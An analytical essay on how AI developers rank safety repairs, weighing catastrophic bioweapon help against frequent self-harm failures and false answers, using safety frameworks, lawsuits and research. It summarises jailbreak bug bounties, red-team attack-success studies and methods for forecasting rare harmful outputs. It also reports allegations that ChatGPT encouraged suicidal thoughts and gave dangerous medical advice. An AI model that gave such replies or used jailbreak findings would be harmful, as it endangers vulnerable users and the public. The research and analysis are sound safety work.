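Finding A probably falls between Sunstein's second and fourth conditions. Experts can give a range for its probability, but the range may be too wide to help much with ranking. The time the precaution takes then matters a great deal. The case for going first is strong for a filter or an access limit that engineers can install in a week, since work on B is delayed by only that week. It is much weaker for a 30-week retraining project if B has to wait for all of it. Sunstein's principle therefore supports a severity floor, or a reserved share, better than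 it supports lexical priority.

### What developers and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI's policy is the most explicit about why some dangers belong in a class of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

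- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
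- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk can meet the criteria even if the harm has never occurred, and OpenAI notes that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". A meets the criteria easily if the model gives more help than a person could already have found elsewhere. B does not meet them, because ten deaths a year is far below the threshold.

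A risk must be more than severe to make the list. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower group for further research, although a nuclear attack could kill thousands. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. So under these criteria, a danger that outsiders can't measure well gets less attention, even though poor measurement is one of the main reasons for a categorical rule.

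The framework sets two thresholds for the areas on the list. A model with "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must have them during development too. In biology, High means the model can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

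Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, and said the company was still working on a framework for them. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. No replacement for the existing framework had appeared by the start of December 2026, so version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to remain in force.

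California sets a much lower threshold. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

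The Californian definition of catastrophic risk depends on how concentrated the harm is as well as how large it is, because the deaths must come from a "single incident". Suppose B killed 1,000 people a year, each after a separate conversation. It would cause a hundred times as many expected deaths as A in the original table and still not count as a catastrophic risk. Supporters of categorical priority can defend this, because separate deaths leave time to notice the problem and respond. But a developer who used the definition to rank fixes would need a separate rule for B.

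The European Union's code of practice requires developers to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. Ordinary false answers like those in C would not qualify, but a fault that made the model useful for a large propaganda campaign might. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its own framework in 2025, but it covers manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* because of the code. OpenAI calls that approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

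In the same document, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk's category determines whether it gets this treatment, but probability still influences the decision. None of these policies gives catastrophic risks strict lexical priority.

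### How little the policies disclose about repairs

Developers seldom disclose in their published documents how they order repairs. A reader who knew all five of OpenAI's criteria still couldn't tell whether its engineers would work on A or B first. OpenAI's incident response plan covers how to assess severity and whom to notify, but the public description does not give an order for fixing the causes.

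Outside reviewers have found the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. On the criterion of putting severe and probable risks first, one developer scored 25% and another 75%. This criterion is closer to ranking by expected harm than to categorical priority, because a developer that considers only severity meets half of it. A low score can therefore mean that a company has chosen a categorical rule or that it has explained no rule. The low overall scores make the second explanation more likely in most cases.

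Bug bounties give a little more information, because they show what developers will pay outsiders to find. The large rewards for faults in what a model writes are mostly for CBRN and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024) offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as these. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that extracted CBRN answers despite the company's newest filters. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for biology fits the same pattern.

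Such rewards bring in more reports like A, so a long list of CBRN findings may reflect where people searched more than where the model is weakest. The rewards are still reasonable if B turns up in ordinary conversation records, since a developer then has less need to pay strangers to find B.

OpenAI's handling of alerts about its own models is the clearest published example of categorical priority in day-to-day work. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI gives the alert the highest priority and calls in its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A likely breach this severe therefore gets priority automatically, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. Pausing is also a small burden compared with a 30-week repair, because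 the teams can restart the work if the alarm proves false.

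## The case for putting frequent harms first

Under the third rule, harm that is already happening comes before harm that is only suspected. A developer who follows it first fixes B (the bad replies in conversations about self-harm), then C (the false information), and then A (the biological weapons help).

Supporters start from the difference in evidence. A developer can see B and C in its own records, and court filings name people whose families blame a chatbot for their deaths. Engineers can tell whether a fix worked by comparing conversations from before and after it. For A, they have only a chain of estimates ending in a probability that nobody can check. Supporters don't think such a guess should take engineers away from helping people who are in trouble now.

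Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but don't argue for putting frequent harms first. They write that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people daily, while forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The 272 experts they surveyed judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI risks, and placed the main responsibility on governments and developers of general-purpose AI. This adds a fairness argument, since the people who suffer from B and C have little power to fix either.

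The appeal to named victims is weaker than it seems, because a fix to B can't help anyone who has already died. It helps people who will talk to the model next month, and we can't name them, just as we can't name the people who would die in a biological attack. Past cases matter for the ranking because they are evidence that the harm is real and could happen again.

### Where the order departs from expected harm

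With the original invented figures, B comes first whether we rank fixes by expected harm or put frequent harms first. Ranking by expected harm narrowly puts A second, but putting frequent harms first makes C second because people are already receiving false answers.

If the estimate for A is right, doing C before A adds about one expected death over the 61 weeks of work. If the danger from A is negligible, doing C first prevents about three expected deaths. If the annual probability of a million deaths is really 1 in 10,000, it adds about 36. The rule therefore does slightly better when the danger from A is negligible, but much worse when the developer has badly underestimated it.

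The two rules also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose A and B took equally long to fix. Their expected harm is equal, so a developer ranking by expected harm would have no preference. A supporter of the third rule would still choose B, because fixing it almost certainly saves lives this year and fixing A almost certainly saves none. Which choice is more cautious depends on whether someone worries more about wasted work, which favors B, or about the worst possible outcome, which favors A.

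Taken literally, the third rule would also put D, the insults, ahead of A, since insults are happening too. Hardly anyone would defend that ranking, so the rule needs a minimum level of seriousness, and whoever sets that minimum still has to compare kinds of harm.

### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

The best public figures on B come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people appear in more than one group. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages.

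OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to the technology news site Digital Trends, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in October 2026. At 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. This is a calculation, not a count by OpenAI, and it assumes the share has stayed the same for a year.

OpenAI warns that this share may change materially as its methods improve, because small errors matter a great deal when the signs are so rare. For example, if 1 user in 1,000 really shows these signs, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users would be wrong about slightly more than half of the people it flags.

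The 1.35 million people in OpenAI's estimate are the "cases" in the formula for expected harm. Many of them may have received a good reply, and some may have received one that helped. To calculate expected harm, a developer also needs the failure rate and the harm per failure, which OpenAI's estimate doesn't include.

### How far the fixes have worked

Supporters have a stronger case when they claim that engineers can check whether a fix for a frequent harm works. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It estimated that replies about self-harm and suicide that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in real use. OpenAI did not give the rate before the update, so outsiders can't work out how many bad replies remained.

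OpenAI also ran tests on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader rated the October version 91% compliant, up from 77% for the August version. When clinicians compared 630 replies, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians' agreement on what counted as a good reply ranged from 71% to 77% across the mental health topics they assessed.

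Long conversations were a known weakness of OpenAI's safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was strengthening them to stay reliable as conversations went on. It also admitted that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. By October 2026, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI was reporting that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

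These are the company's own tests, but some outside research had similar results. Digital Trends describes a study involving City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But in the same month, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

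These measurements cover what the model writes, not whether fewer people hurt themselves. Still, a developer can learn within weeks whether a change has improved replies about self-harm, and then decide whether to continue.

The case for keeping B at the top also weakens once it has been partly fixed. Suppose a first fix in the invented queue removes 65% of the harm from B, leaving 3.5 expected deaths a year. If a second ten-week fix removed 65% of what was left, it would prevent about 0.23 expected deaths a year per week of work. Ranking by expected harm would then put both A, at 0.33, and C, at 0.25, ahead of B. A rule that puts B first for as long as anyone is suffering from it would still rank it above both.

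### Deaths and lawsuits by October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 to long conversations with ChatGPT, according to Digital Trends. The newspaper associated the cases with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, although other models were also involved in some of them. It counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

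Other counts are higher because they cover more kinds of cases. In early 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) names the people in five wrongful-death claims, aged 16 to 48. By June at least 18 related suits had joined the coordinated proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. By mid-October OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

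Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October eight more states filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and of exposing children to dangerous advice. Arkansas also goes beyond frequent harms by seeking to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

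These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes responsibility. After Adam Raine died at 16, the company denied his parents' claims and argued that his own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Verdicts may not settle whether a chatbot contributed to a death. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several unresolved points of law, including whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service, and a court could reject a claim on that ground alone.

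### Distress that was already there and harm the model added

To rank B, a developer needs to know how many deaths fixing the model would prevent, which is different from how many people talked to the model before they died. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will always have some who are suicidal.

Suppose ChatGPT's users die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the worldwide rate. Among 900 million users, that would be 90,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised the rate by 1%, 900 more people would die each year, and the rise would be very hard to detect in the total. If it lowered the rate by 1%, for instance by persuading people to call a helpline, it would save 900 lives a year, but these would not show up in lawsuits. The seven suicides in the news are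 therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm, because some of those people might have died anyway, and the families of others who died may never have seen their conversations with the chatbot.

The lawsuits describe different ways a model might add to the danger. Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal who died at 24, had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder. Her mother's complaint alleges that she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months, that it encouraged those thoughts, and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. In a case like this, the person was already at risk, and the question is how much the replies raised that risk, or how much a better reply would have lowered it.

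The complaint over Mathias Habib, who died at 15, makes a stronger causal claim. It alleges that he was a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the model created a danger instead of mishandling one. Some surviving plaintiffs make a similar claim about delusions. Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, says he had no mental illness before ChatGPT drew him into a crisis, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*.

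Deaths among people who already had a diagnosis still matter to the ranking, but the developer should count only the risk that the fault added. If a bad reply raises someone's chance of dying from 1% to 2%, the fault added one percentage point, whatever caused the original 1%. The developer usually can't observe either figure, because it sees the conversation but seldom learns what happened to the person.

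The number of deaths per bad reply for B is therefore still a guess, like the probability of catastrophe for A. The guess for B is better informed, because there are individual cases to investigate and a developer can at least rule out some values. If one in ten bad replies led to a death, for example, there would probably be far more known cases.

### False answers and what they lead to

False answers are easy to observe, but linking them to serious harm is hard. Error rates also vary so much by model and question that no single figure describes how common false answers are.

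*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on how people respond to AI's claims. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

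Compared with the control group, AI moved people's views by about 13 points. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions by 8.3. The debaters had cash incentives and time to research the topics, but they still did worse than the AI, even after coaching that let them practise against it. They matched it only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length.

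In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to professional canvassers and 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI.

The researchers think AI gained its advantage by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when they slowed it down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Participants' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. A developer who relies on user complaints to measure C will therefore probably underestimate it.

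However, the effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the effect on giving had disappeared too.

The experiments also differ from C because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, whereas C covers false answers that a model gives to ordinary questions. Participants were paid, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, which a propagandist would struggle to arrange with millions of voters. Hackenburg and colleagues say that estimating the net effect on society would require knowing how often AI persuasion replaces other kinds, and for whom. The experiments show that AI can change opinions, including with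 false claims, but they don't measure how much damage that does.

A few allegations link false answers to physical harm more directly. The state lawsuits allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, and Hindustan Times reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly told her to reduce her epilepsy medication. These cases suggest that a developer should divide C before ranking it. Suppose that 1 million of the 50 million false answers in the invented queue concern medicines, and that one in 100,000 of those leads to a death. That would mean 10 expected deaths a year, twice the original estimate for all of C. A fix for medical answers alone might then deserve a place near the top, even if errors about film release dates could wait.

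### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version, which introduced the five criteria for tracking a capability, dropped persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for instance to swing an election.

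OpenAI put other measures in its place. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the company's rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. An AI safety researcher outside the company, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found this reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

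Critics thought OpenAI had become less cautious at the wrong time. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks less priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion on its secondary list of risks for further research. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts that much of the problem needs a response from society but does not think this excuses the company.

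Later evidence partly supports each side. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers can measure persuasion under controlled conditions, which weakens the objection that it is too vague to test. But their experiments took seven months and thousands of participants, so a developer could not easily repeat them before every release. The effects also faded quickly, which makes it harder to argue that a persuasive model will change an election, though repeated conversations might have a larger effect than a single one.

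Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, raised a different objection with Goldman and Kahn. She argued that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, even if it isn't to a country. The Habib complaint alleges this kind of harm, in which a chatbot talked a teenager into a belief that led to his death. Harms to one person at a time are unlikely to reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm unless the company adds the cases together.

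### What "low severity" leaves out

The worst harm from a single failure of B is a death, so B is not low severity, though people who put catastrophic findings first sometimes describe faults like B and C that way. Saeri and colleagues used a scale on which 1 to 99 casualties counted as "substantial", in the middle range between negligible and catastrophic. B doesn't cause many deaths in one event, which may be a good reason to treat it differently, but that doesn't make any of the deaths less serious.

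The label fits C better, since most false answers do little or no damage. But developers rank whole faults in a repair queue, and a fault that causes slight harm 50 million times may do more total damage than one that causes grave harm once. A developer who grades only single answers will miss that total.

The experts in the Delphi study seem to have had such totals in mind. Participants in this kind of study give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the severity of 24 AI risks for the next five years, each covering the risks they knew about. Assuming no new safety measures, false or misleading information came fifth, with an average of 3.44 out of 5. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the study treated as one risk, averaged only slightly higher, at 3.49.

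The gap was wider for the worst outcomes. On average, the experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (margin of error 8.9% to 18.1%) and weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance (15.1% to 27.5%), so the margins overlap. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, they still gave five risks a chance above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks at 12% but not false information.

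"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on the scale of a civilisation, so 12.8% is not the experts' estimate of the chance that false information will kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

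The study is good evidence against dismissing false information as minor. It gives less support to the rule of putting frequent harms first, because the experts rated a whole category of risk across all AI systems, while a developer has to rank one fault in one model. Their high rating for false information also rests partly on the chance that it leads to a catastrophe. Someone who puts C near the top because false information might bring down a democracy relies on the same kind of uncertain estimate that supporters of this rule reject for A.

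## What the absence of incidents shows

Nobody has seen finding A, the help with a biological weapon, in real use. Anyone who wants to fix B and C first can cite this as evidence that A is unlikely to kill people. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the developer's records would look different if the danger were real.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a quick way to work out what a count of zero rules out. Suppose each conversation has the same small probability *p* of producing usable help with a weapon, and that the result of one conversation doesn't affect another. The chance that a single conversation is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run of harmless conversations would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give such a run less than a 5% chance.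 The largest value left is the one for which:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. A developer who checks 10 million conversations and finds no help with weapons can put the bound at 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a billion conversations could still include up to about 300 cases, and language models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

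The 300 is the upper limit consistent with the evidence, and the true number may be zero. Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects not seen in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make some of them look more common than they are. Regulators still prefer it to estimating frequency from spontaneous reports. A developer who uses complaints or news stories to judge how common a fault is makes the mistake that regulators warn against.

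The rule is much less useful for the annual probability of a catastrophe, because each trial lasts a year. The break-even probability for A was 3 in 100,000 a year, so showing by this method that the true probability is lower would take 100,000 years without a catastrophe. A record without catastrophes also barely changes an existing estimate. After ten years without one, the developer who thought A's annual probability was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 would reduce its confidence in the highest value from 33.33% to 33.31%, because ten such years were 99.9% likely even if that value was right.

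### Why a count of zero can mislead

Most of the 10 million conversations come from people who have no interest in weapons. If one in a million comes from someone who wants to build one, the developer has seen only ten relevant attempts. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is slightly too high for such small samples.)

Attempts also depend on one another. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times is closer to one trial than to 1,000, and when someone publishes a prompt that works, many people can succeed on the same day. Attackers also drop prompts that the model refuses and try new ones, so the probability, which the rule treats as fixed, can rise over time.

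Monitoring also misses some cases. When a drug trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A developer can account for thoroughness by dividing the bound by *d*, the share of real cases its monitoring catches, which gives 3/(*n* × *d*). If monitoring catches one case in ten, 10 million conversations without an alert are consistent with up to 3,000 cases per billion conversations.

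However, a person who gets dangerous information out of a model will not necessarily attack anyone. Some will be curious or testing the safeguards, and others will lack the skill or materials to go further. People could therefore get such information in 300 of a billion conversations without any deaths resulting.

The absence of incidents also doesn't show that the model is unable to give this help, since the red team has already obtained it. At most, it suggests that few people have tried and succeeded.

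### Forecasting failures too rare for a test to show

Developers can learn more from a small test than how many times the model failed. Most tests send each prompt once and record whether the model gave a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer to it. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a single try. But if people send a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

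The method uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score that rises with *p*:

*score = −ln(−ln p)*

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If one prompt in *n* exceeds a given score, then:

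*ln(1/n) = a × score + b*

Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

The straight line implies that −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves each time and is 16 for the worst of 100 prompts. That prompt works about once in 9 million tries. The worst of 1,000 prompts works about once in 3,000 tries, the worst of 10,000 works 2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 works 14% of the time. A red team that tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably report no failures, yet the public would soon find a prompt that works one time in seven.

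In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and their base models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method, and underestimates can falsely reassure a developer.

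Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test on complete answers, the method predicted correctly 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would work in more than half of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) supports the general approach. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably predict how likely the other 70% were to include one above a chosen level of danger.

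The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source and did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. For A, then, the method can show that a particular kind of attack will probably succeed once enough people try it, even if nobody has succeeded yet, but it can't rule out a kind of attack that nobody tested.

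### What red teams were told to look for

A short list of red-team findings can mislead in the same way as a clean incident record, because someone decided where the team should look. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much that decision matters. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had given to human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model then generated 100 attacks from each version and ran them against five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

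Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). Medium-length instructions succeeded less often (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

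One result especially relevant to catastrophic findings comes from GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded of the five models. Attacks on it succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named one notorious poison. A red team with the narrower instructions would have reported that the model was safer. However, the judging program did not grade severity, so the extra successes may have been less dangerous.

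The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the rest, because these features came with the original instructions, and other differences between those instructions could explain the gap. The attackers were models, and human testers may react differently, though Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable attacker.

None of these differences alone would make a dangerous model look safe. Leaving a harm out of the instructions altogether is a bigger problem. If a developer tells its red team to look for weapons help, a lack of reports about self-harm conversations is no evidence about B. Likewise, if the team spends its time on ordinary users, a lack of reports about weapons help is no evidence about that risk. A developer can guard against both errors by recording what it asked the team to test and marking every other harm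 as untested instead of giving it a count of zero.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work, even though they can't run a trial of a biological attack. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

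Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

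The lack of a significant difference needs the same caution as any other count near zero, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The trial helps estimate one factor in the calculation for A. Suppose that, without AI, the probability of novices causing an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If their chance of causing one rose in line with their success in the laboratory, and no more of them tried, AI would add 0.42 in 100,000 at the middle estimate and 1.62 in 100,000 at the top of the range. Both are below the break-even probability, so B would stay first. But the trial doesn't measure the starting probability, and if that were ten times higher, even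 the middle estimate would add 4.2 in 100,000 and put A first.

The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so their work was easier than a real attempt. But the models are now more than a year old, and people with scientific training might gain more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. Scale Labs studied biology tasks done on a computer and found that novices with AI consistently beat those limited to internet search and outperformed trained experts on several tests. Hands-on skill may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the laboratory trial, both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

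### How far the evidence moves forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 77 people about the trial: 30 with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

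The respondents also estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked what the respondents' estimate would be if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median was 0.7%.

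The trial lowered the median risk estimate by a third, and a strikingly bad result would have slightly more than doubled it. Either change is small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. Before they saw the results, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

An earlier survey had more worrying results. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test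 of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, this means the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%. But the panel that considered the laboratory trial later that year also started from 0.3%. The panels and their definitions of an outbreak differed, but the second panel doesn't seem to have treated success on the test as a fivefold increase in danger. People's answers to "what if" questions are therefore a poor guide to how much they will change their minds when the condition comes true.

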